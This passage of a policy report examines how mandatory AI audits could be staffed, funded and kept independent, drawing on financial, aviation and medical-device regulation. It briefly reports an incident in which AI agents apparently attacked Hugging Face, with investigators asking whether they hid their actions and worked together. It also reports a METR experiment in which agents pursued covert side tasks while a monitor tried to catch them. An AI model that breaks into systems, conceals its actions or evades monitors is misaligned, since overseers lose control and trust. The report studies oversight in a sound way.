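| 8 frontier developers once a year, four Apollo-sized teams | 416 | 72 |
| 5,000 high-risk uses | 10 | 1,087 |
| 5,000 high-risk uses, lighter check | 2 | 217 |

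Auditing each company once a year takes a sixth as many auditors as auditing every release to the same depth. With the same workforce, a legislature could therefore require either deeper audits or more frequent ones.

The figure of 42 auditors is also an average, enough for about four audits at a time. If all eight developers planned a release for the same month, they would need 80 auditors at once. The other 38 could not go without work between busy months, so either the permanent workforce would have to be larger than 42 or some developers would have to wait for an audit.

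AVERI's budget gives a rough idea of the cost. Fortune reports that the institute wanted $13 million for 14 staff over two years. That comes to about $464,000 per person per year, or $10,000 per working week. At that rate, an audit of 40 person-weeks would cost about $400,000 and an Apollo-sized one about $1 million. These figures are close to Brundage and colleagues' estimates for AAL-1 and AAL-2, though AVERI is a think tank and an auditor would also have to buy computing power. Paying 42 auditors would cost about $19 million a year, so METR's new commitments alone could cover them for more than three years.

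The estimate for high-risk uses is much less certain, because the figure of 5,000 uses is an assumption. If each audit takes ten person-weeks, adding or removing 1,000 uses changes the result by about 217 auditors. Ten person-weeks may also be too many for a simple system. The European Commission estimates that verification costs €3,000–7,500, which would pay for one or two weeks of work by a specialist who costs €150,000 a year. The lighter check in the table is based on that estimate. EU law also lets the makers of most high-risk systems assess themselves, so it requires far fewer outside audits than there are systems.

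### Different shortages for models and uses

Very few people can audit frontier models, and the developers all want to hire them. Each model may behave in ways that its predecessors didn't, so an existing audit procedure may miss a new model's main risk. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because it cannot audit a role that it lacks. On this view, a developer with specialists in training data, reinforcement learning and chip security needs an audit team with all three, and hiring more general auditors would not help.

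High-risk uses need far more auditors, but much of the work repeats. An auditor who has measured selection rates in one hiring tool can use nearly the same method on the next. The harder part is knowledge of the field, since auditing a tool that reads X-rays requires a radiologist and auditing a credit-scoring tool requires someone who knows lending law. Such experts are plentiful, and a course on testing AI could prepare many of them.

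Deadlines can create a shortage even if there are enough auditors to do the work over a full year. If the makers of 5,000 systems all wanted a ten-week audit in the half-year before a law took effect, they would need about 2,170 auditors, twice as many as if the audits were spread over the year. Medical-device makers in Europe faced a shortage of bodies approved to assess their products after the rules changed.

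### Pay, clearances, computing power and specialists

Auditors compete for staff with the companies they audit. Fortune reports that those companies often hire away the few people who understand both the technology and its governance. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said the organisation struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. A developer can also try to buy an evaluator. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

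Some people do move from AI companies to auditors. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced that the economist Tom Cunningham had joined from OpenAI. Recruits like him bring inside knowledge that auditors lack, but a non-profit that depends on people willing to earn less cannot expect to grow quickly.

Donations may also be a poor way to fund audits that the law requires every year. "You need an ecosystem, you need a viable business model for this," Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Fees from developers would be steadier but could make auditors less independent.

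Security clearances restrict the pool further. The government's voluntary reviews of frontier models rely on a classified testing programme, according to Hyperdimensional, so a private auditor without clearance cannot see what officials tested or found. Private auditors could still examine most company practices without clearance, but a law may have to assign detailed tests related to nuclear or biological weapons to government staff, or pay for some private auditors to get clearance.

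Auditors also have to protect what developers show them. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models and used up many of its credits. In May others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an exposed connection. METR (2026) considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security. A new firm would need similar protection before a developer gave it access to an unreleased model, and would have to pay for it before earning any fees.

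Computing power can be as expensive as staff. AISI's long simulated attacks cost $85 per run with two Claude models. At that price, an auditor who wanted 30,000 runs to show that a failure is rare would pay about $2.5 million. METR relies on free use of the companies' models, and OpenAI is paying Transluce's computing costs. Without such help, smaller auditors could afford only short tests, which would miss abilities that appear after hours of work.

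Specialists in hacking and biology are scarce for different reasons. Many companies already employ penetration testers, who could learn to test AI. Few biologists have worked on weapons risks, and fewer of those know how to get the best performance from a model. METR can't fill either gap just by hiring more people like its current staff. In the 2024 project with METR, RAND was to contribute expertise on misuse, and METR was to contribute expertise on what AI systems can do by themselves.

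### Accreditation and training

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several levels of certificate and separate endorsements for specialities. A biologist could qualify to test whether a model helps people make weapons without having to know how a company protects its model weights. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms, that could revoke accreditation.

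This would help customers recognise competent newcomers and show accounting firms which skills to acquire before entering the market. But certification wouldn't itself train auditors. If applicants needed experience on several frontier audits, almost nobody outside the existing groups would qualify, and the programme would make the shortage worse at first. Developers may also have to choose their first auditors before California has designated any, because its criteria for doing so are due in January 2028, the same month Illinois's audit requirement begins.

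New auditors will probably have to train on real audits, since much of what they need to know is secret. Suppose the field had 50 experienced auditors and each could train one newcomer a year, who could then do the same. There would be 100 auditors after one year and 400 after three, nearly enough to meet the highest estimate of the number needed for frontier models. But the auditors doing the training would have less time for their own audits, and some newcomers would leave to work for developers.

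### Shared tests and consortia

Auditors can save work by sharing tests. In February 2025 the company Scale AI announced in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* that developers could test a model once and share the results with government institutes in several countries. It argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own costly testing systems. Scale AI had a commercial interest in this argument because it sold testing, but if three governments each spend 40 person-weeks running the same tests, 80 of those 120 person-weeks add little. RAND and METR promised to share the tools from their joint project so that new organisations could enter the field more easily.

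Sharing works best for routine checks. Developers can easily train their models on a test that everyone uses, so auditors still need their own scenarios. Tests also become less useful as models improve, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol, so somebody has to keep building harder ones.

Consortia would make better use of existing experts. Brundage described to Fortune a "dream team" with people from an audit firm, a penetration-testing firm, an AI safety non-profit and perhaps a university. A hacking specialist could join for the two weeks when the team needs one, then return to other work. METR and Redwood have worked together in this way on a small scale. But combining organisations doesn't increase the number of specialists, and the developer must trust each extra partner with its secrets.

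### Phased duties

A legislature can start with the few most capable models and extend the requirement as the workforce grows. The FRONTIER Act has a version of this. The duty to undergo licensed assessment would not begin until a verifier had room for a client, so a company would not break the law because every auditor was busy. But if no suitable verifier applied, or the government was slow to license one, the duty would never begin. A fixed date gives auditors a better reason to invest in staff, and a fallback such as a government assessment could cover any developer that cannot find an auditor.

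Phasing in audits for high-risk uses could spread the work over several years, for example by starting with medical care and leaving lower-stakes tools until later. Staggered deadlines would also prevent the rush that a single deadline causes.

### AI-assisted auditing

AI can read records of tests and staff discussions much faster than people can, and auditors already depend on it. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that it gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, the team acknowledged in its report that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

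How well one model can check another also depends on how capable each of them is. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents pursued a second task alongside their assigned one while another model tried to detect this. The relative strength of the two models affected how often the second task was detected. This is a problem for outside auditors, who may have only public models to examine a stronger, unreleased one. They could ask to use the developer's newest model, but it might overlook faults that it shares with the model under examination.

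If AI halved the human work in each audit, the basic estimate for frontier releases would fall from 42 auditors to 21. That saving is plausible for sorting logs and repeating standard tests, where a person can check a sample of the results. It is much less plausible for interviews or for judging whether a company's safety argument is sound, which need the most experienced auditors.

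## Can auditors be independent of the companies?

Auditors can be reasonably independent of the companies they audit, but under current arrangements, auditors of frontier models depend heavily on the developer. The developer chooses the auditor, decides what the auditor sees and negotiates what the public may read. In a randomised trial with factories in India, auditors reported far more honestly once the factories no longer chose or paid them. That change would be harder to make for frontier models, because there are few auditors and their findings are difficult to check.

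### How dependence arises

An auditor can depend on a developer financially without being bribed. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for another five years. If a harsh report makes the developer 30 percentage points more likely to hire someone else, writing it costs the auditor $1.5 million in expected fees. Softening the report costs nothing unless somebody finds out. If an inspector rechecks one audit in ten and always spots a softened finding, the penalty must exceed $15 million to remove the financial incentive to soften the report. If the inspector rechecks half of all audits, a penalty of just over $3 million is enough.

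The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a ban on fees that depend on the result, like the one in Illinois, isn't enough. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may still believe future work depends on favourable findings. They wanted progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors.

Access can create the same pressure as money. METR does not take payment from developers for its assessments, but it needs access to their unreleased models and their staff's time. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". If a developer shuts an evaluator out, the evaluator can no longer study that developer's newest models.

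Many of the people who know enough to audit a frontier developer own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. A stricter rule might leave too few auditors, and former employees of a private company often can't sell their shares quickly. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task.

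Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. If an auditor worked only for the eight frontier developers in the earlier estimate and earned the same from each, each would provide 12.5% of its fees. To stay below 10%, the auditor would need other clients, such as banks that use AI for lending.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

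OpenAI paid no fee for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack but had a good deal of influence over it. On July 29, 2026, METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions. Six resembled ones METR had already proposed for such cases: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

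The agreement excluded several questions that a regulator would probably have asked. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. They also did not assess OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs.

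The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them a broader set of 1,196 transcripts for the third visit. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

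OpenAI gave the team free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the agreement. It also limited the published report to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR could tell readers whether important information was missing, and it stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted.

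METR admits in a footnote that its relationship with developers affected the report. The researchers knew that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and this influenced their judgement as they drafted and edited the report and agreed on redactions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI.

METR stands by its conclusions, and the report contains much that embarrasses OpenAI, so the influence was probably limited. But readers cannot tell which sentences would have been stronger without it. A law requiring developers to admit investigators after a serious incident would largely remove this pressure, because a developer could not respond to a harsh report by refusing access the next time.

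### Evaluators inside the company

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that frontier developers let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Krywko reports that at Anthropic, these evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

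Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such access. Evaluators used to receive only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo argues that testing this version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers all the places where a model runs. Apollo wants to do this work itself, but the argument holds regardless of who does it.

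Critics worry that embedded evaluators will grow too close to the company's staff. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, imagines them going to staff drinks on Friday nights and finding it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both also object to the redaction clause. Chiodo thinks a proposal that starts by reserving a right to redact has already failed, and Edwards expects the company to choose what to remove for political and commercial reasons.

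Yet it is difficult to give auditors the access to people that Chiodo considers essential without some of the closeness he fears. Goyal and colleagues describe a spectrum where a few embedded evaluators have deep access at one end, and many outside auditors have less access but more independence at the other. A developer could use both by having one team gather evidence inside the company and a second team, which never worked there, review the conclusions. The second team would notice weak reasoning, but not questions the first team had avoided out of politeness.

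### Control over publication

Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as late as October 5, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. They had also discussed having staff watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. A contract that Reuters saw can prevent evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

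Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators from past collaborations controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they established a working relationship. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

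Both accounts may be accurate, since one source said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by October 8. But Anthropic confirmed in its reply that a new evaluator needs its approval to publish. If other developers did the same, much of the additional auditing the field needs would start under the least independent terms.

A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would publish its risk assessments of the company. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre Claude a METR*, Anthropic's staff can share almost anything with METR except user data, legal information and details of model architecture. Anthropic can ask for redactions only in categories defined in advance. Excluding architecture may matter for safety, because a model's design affects how much of its reasoning people can read.

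Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was to be Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership to bring Claude to Accenture's corporate clients, so Faculty's owner has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation, even if Faculty's staff do careful work.

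AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, calls for evaluators to have no other significant business with the developer and to accept no payment that depends on their findings. It also calls for them to have full editorial control, direct contact with the company's board, funding that continues even if their report is unflattering, and protection from retaliation by the developer in court.

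Under the letter's proposals, redactions would also be temporary and allowed only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Readers could eventually judge whether a redaction was justified, and the time limit might do developers little harm, since many technical secrets lose their value as newer models appear. Some signatories run evaluation organisations and would benefit from better access and secure funding, although they could also lose clients because of the ban on other business.

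OpenAI has agreed to quite different publication terms for different assessments:

| Assessment at OpenAI | What the evaluators can publish | What OpenAI can remove | Whether they can tell readers about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of agents (METR and Redwood, July–August) | A broad summary | Sensitive information | Not independently |
| Hugging Face attack (METR and Redwood, July–August) | A detailed report | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Yes |
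| Subversion by models (Apollo, from November) | Two reports | Confidential information, but not a finding because it is unfavourable | Yes, including how redactions affect the conclusions |

METR and Redwood accepted the terms in the first row for a pilot and said they expected more transparency in future evaluations, according to Channel NewsAsia's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026). Apollo's terms are better, though OpenAI can still remove the evidence behind a conclusion. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to thezvi.

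Goodfire's work is harder to classify as an audit, because it will help OpenAI find and fix faults during training, and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. thezvi thinks it looks like contract work. This help may well make the models safer, but a firm that helped repair a model should not certify the repair.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face case.

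Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was actually fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing intellectual property, and the three researchers wrote in their open letter that he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

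Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's e-mail. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), she said she had once needed the access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside group. It denies firing anyone for raising concerns and says it agrees with the letter's recommendations, which include continued work with outside evaluators. METR declined to comment.

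The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not published details that would let outsiders check its account, and the researchers have an interest in defending theirs. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who saw colleagues dismissed may now hesitate to speak to an assessor. A written list of what staff may share, agreed before the assessment starts, would protect employees who follow it as well as the company's genuine secrets.

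The November agreement bars Apollo from publishing information from such conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. These rules protect OpenAI from a single employee's mistaken remarks, but an employee's warning about something undocumented may never reach the public.

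### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants had to choose and pay their own outside environmental auditor each year. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

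The trial covered 473 plants over two years. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for the new arrangement and left the rest with the old one. Each plant under the new arrangement got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then visited some of the plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

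Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as though the auditors had chosen numbers that would pass. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit.

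Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported truthfully only under the new one, so incentives rather than a lack of skill must explain most of the false reports. Pollution also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. These plants presumably expected the regulator to act on honest readings, so pollution might not fall if a regulator ignored audit reports.

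The trial combined random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The repeat measurements may have been essential, and they are much easier for smoke than for AI. An engineer can measure a chimney's smoke again and compare the two numbers. An inspector could rerun some of an AI auditor's tests or check that the evidence in the report exists, but could not measure in the same way whether a developer's safety argument is sound.

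The results apply best to high-risk uses such as hiring software, where an inspector can recalculate selection rates from the same records and there could be many auditors to assign. For frontier models, the more likely danger is that auditors will accept a narrow scope or soften their wording. Many of Gujarat's auditors apparently invented results, but there is no evidence that any frontier evaluator has done so.

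### What financial auditing shows

Financial auditing in the United States has a much longer record than AI auditing, and in its best-known failure the auditor also stood to lose large fees if it challenged its client. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron, about $27 million of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Enron had hidden large debts in separate partnerships, and it went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen gave up auditing public companies that year. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm had already collapsed.

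Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The partner in charge of an audit must change every five years. Independent directors, not managers, hire the auditor and set the fee, but the company still pays it.

The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors and can fine them or bar them from the work. Public companies and brokers fund it through compulsory fees. In its 2024 inspections, the board found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in 39% of the audits it reviewed, down from 46% in 2023. For the four largest American firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%.

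Such a deficiency does not mean the company's accounts were wrong, and the rate for all audits is probably lower because inspectors focus on riskier ones. Still, more than 20 years after Enron, financial auditors often fall short even though they have detailed standards and permanent inspectors. AI auditors have neither, so legislators should expect many of the first mandatory AI audits to be poor.

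Inspections do seem to help. Some countries have prevented the PCAOB from inspecting their auditors. In a 2016 study of foreign companies listed in the United States, Phillip Lamoreaux found that auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely than those it could not to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls. The countries may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

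The Act's most disputed cost comes from its rules on internal controls, which require larger companies to have their auditor check those controls. In a 2009 survey, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that companies subject to that check spent about $2.3 million a year on average to comply with the rules, down from $2.9 million before a reform in 2007. For a developer with revenue of $500 million, the Illinois threshold, $2.3 million would be about 0.5% of revenue. Small companies bore a heavier burden. In a 2010 study, Peter Iliev compared companies just above and below a size threshold and concluded that the rules made reported earnings more cautious but reduced the market value of small firms.

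### Which remedies would work for AI?

**Assignment and pooled fees.** A regulator could copy the Gujarat arrangement by assigning auditors from an approved list and paying them from a levy on all frontier developers. By the earlier estimate, 48 audits a year would cost about $19 million, or $2.4 million for each of eight developers. The auditor in the invented example would then not expect to lose fees by writing a harsh report, because the developer could not replace the auditor.

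Having the regulator assign auditors works less well when only two or three organisations can do the job. A developer may also have good reasons to reject an auditor, such as the auditor's ties to a competitor, so it should be able to object and let the regulator decide. Officials could also assign lenient auditors to companies they favour. Choosing at random among qualified auditors would make that harder.

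**Rotation.** Changing auditors limits how long loyalty can build up, but every new auditor has to learn how the company works. The European Union makes public companies change their audit firm, normally after ten years. Italy had a similar rule earlier, and Mara Cameran and colleagues found in a 2015 study that audit quality there was lower in the first three years after a change. A frontier AI developer may replace most of its models and testing methods in that time. Replacing a few members of the audit team at a time would preserve more knowledge than changing firms, and there are currently few firms to rotate between.

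**Supervision of auditors.** The PCAOB-style body that Brundage and colleagues propose could be small if it covered only frontier models. If it rechecked ten of the 48 audits each year, and each recheck took 20 person-weeks, it would need four or five full-time inspectors. It could also read unredacted reports and settle disputes over what developers may redact. But its inspectors would come from the same small group as the auditors, and it would need political protection. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision.

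Demis Hassabis has proposed a standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. Industry would fund it, the government would oversee it, and independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would staff it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed such a body, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against it, according to Scripps News.

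Shared funding would make an auditor less dependent on any one developer, but not on the industry as a whole. Three or four companies could provide most of the budget and press together for easier tests. The fees should therefore be compulsory, and the companies should not control the budget or appoint the leadership. Hassabis takes as his model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Even with that oversight, FINRA missed opportunities to uncover a multibillion-dollar fraud by the financier Allen Stanford, as a committee of its own board concluded in 2009.

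**Competing licensed verifiers.** Fathom argues that verifiers will improve their methods if they compete, and that the government can revoke the licence of any verifier whose work fails in practice. The threat of losing a licence works only if someone can recognise bad work before a disaster. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier could keep its licence for years and win clients from stricter ones. Competition would be much safer if the regulator assigned verifiers to developers and rechecked some of their work, because verifiers could then compete on quality without needing to please the developers.

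If victims could sue a careless auditor, the auditor would have another reason to resist pressure from the developer. But few organisations would accept unlimited liability for a billion-dollar disaster in return for a $1 million fee. Capping liability at ten times the fee would limit the auditor's loss to $10 million. If the auditor had a one-in-ten chance of being caught, its expected penalty would be $1 million, less than the $1.5 million in expected fees it gains by softening its report in the invented example. If a regulator assigned and paid the auditor, that gain would largely disappear, and even liability with a modest cap would give the auditor a reason to be careful.

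## How has approval before use worked in other industries?

Approval before use has worked best for products that change slowly and fail in ways specialists know how to measure. It has failed badly when examiners relied on the maker for facts the maker had reasons to hide, as with the Boeing 737 MAX and a French brand of breast implant. It has also delayed useful medicines and devices for years. AI tools for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis are similar enough to these products that legislators could copy much of the method, but frontier models are not.

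The table summarises four regimes in which most products need an outsider's approval.

| | Aircraft (US) | Medical devices (EU) | Medicines (US) | Nuclear reactors (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), partly through the maker's own staff | Private "notified body" | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) |
| Standard | Detailed design rules, with special conditions for new features | General safety and performance requirements | Substantial evidence that the drug works, and benefits that outweigh the risks | Reasonable assurance of adequate protection for the public |
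| Who pays | The public for FAA staff; the maker for delegated staff and tests | The maker | The maker, through fixed fees, and the public | Mostly the applicant, by the hour |
| Usual time | 3–5 years for a changed design, 5–9 for a new one | Often 13–18 months | 6 or 10 months of review, after years of trials | Once several years; now a limit of 18 months |
| After approval | Checks on the factory and each plane; grounding | Audits and renewal of certificates | Safety reports, new warnings, withdrawal | Resident inspectors; orders to shut down |

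### Aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

An American airliner needs a type certificate for its design, a production certificate for the factory and an airworthiness certificate for each finished plane. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases. Early on, before the certification flight tests, the FAA and the manufacturer agree on which rules the design must meet and which test, analysis or simulation will show that it meets each one. If the existing rules do not cover a feature, the FAA writes special conditions for it.

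The FAA has more than 1,300 certification staff and has delegated part of the work since the 1920s. At Boeing, employees called authorised representatives check designs on the agency's behalf. The FAA says this has never meant letting companies certify their own aircraft, because it supervises the representatives and stays directly involved with new technology.

The Boeing 737 MAX showed the weakness of this arrangement. The FAA certified the design in 2017 after about five years of work. The plane's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

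Boeing had evidence of the danger long before the crashes. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the condition catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew of this result, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA (*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020). In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might require more certification work and pilot training. An authorised representative agreed to the plan.

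In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed. Hours later the FAA approved Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who approved the removal did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash. Also in 2016, Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives, and 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure".

The committee's Democratic staff wrote that report, but the Department of Transportation's inspector general also concluded that Boeing's structure did not give the delegated staff enough independence. The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that process was inadequate for new technology in an existing model. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Its own pilots had tested MCAS in flight, which shows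 how little a test can reveal to someone who doesn't know what to look for.

Public funding did not fully protect the FAA from Boeing's influence either. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favor. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee later reported that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again.

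Congress tightened the law on certifying aircraft in 2020, and the Boeing 737 MAX 10 is the first airliner certified under the act's full requirements, according to CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026). Boeing made nearly 1,000 test flights, totalling more than 2,000 hours (Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026)). The FAA approved the plane in October 2026, nearly ten years after Boeing unveiled it. By then airlines were waiting for 1,555 of the planes, according to WBJB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). Both technical problems and regulation caused the delay.

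The long review did improve the planes. Before approving the smaller MAX 7 in August 2026, the FAA (2026) required a redesigned anti-ice system, because the old one could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it. But MAX planes that the FAA had approved years earlier had the same fault, and their pilots had been working around it since 2023.

The FAA has also tested whether it can trust Boeing with the last step, issuing airworthiness certificates. It took this task away from Boeing for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks for some planes. Their findings on production quality were comparable over eight months, and the FAA gave the task back to Boeing in July 2026 (FAA, 2026). This is better evidence than an assurance from Boeing, but Boeing's staff knew the agency was comparing the results.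 The comparison also tested how well Boeing builds an approved design, whereas the fault that caused the crashes was in the design itself.

Flying has become far safer under this system. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that passenger deaths on airlines worldwide fell from one per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Certification is only one of the reasons. Brundage and colleagues also list simulation, mandatory accident reports and government research.

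### Medical devices in Europe

Private organisations called notified bodies, not government agencies, approve most medical devices in Europe. National authorities authorise these bodies to assess devices. The maker chooses and pays the notified body, and cannot sell the device without its certificate.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) abused this system for years by filling many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical grade it had declared. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. The notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It did not examine PIP's business records or have the implants tested in that period. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

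The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or check business records, though they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. PIP's purchase records could have shown that it was buying too little medical silicone for the number of implants it sold. An auditor of an AI company could similarly compare a developer's records of computing use with the training it has declared.

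The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires unannounced audits at least once every five years and better clinical evidence. Notified bodies, the organizations that certify devices, had to qualify again, and makers needed new certificates even for devices that had been on sale for decades. By October 2022, makers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new rules and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, according to a European Commission survey.

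The EU responded by postponing its deadlines. It had already moved the start of the regulation from 2020 to 2021 because of the pandemic. Devices with old certificates were supposed to comply by May 2024, but in 2023 the EU gave makers of the riskiest devices until the end of 2027 and makers of most others until the end of 2028, 18 years after the discovery of the PIP fraud. Mondaq's *The EU Medical Device Shake‑Up* (2026) reports that the backlog has slowed innovation and that some companies have reconsidered launching products in Europe.

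In December 2025 the Commission proposed to relax parts of the regulation. Certificates would no longer expire after five years, and notified bodies would instead review each device periodically according to its risk. Routine audits would take place every two years, some remotely (Mondaq, *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*, 2026). The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on December 3, 2026. It wants to allow some device updates without a full new assessment and to remove duplicate requirements for medical AI, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*.

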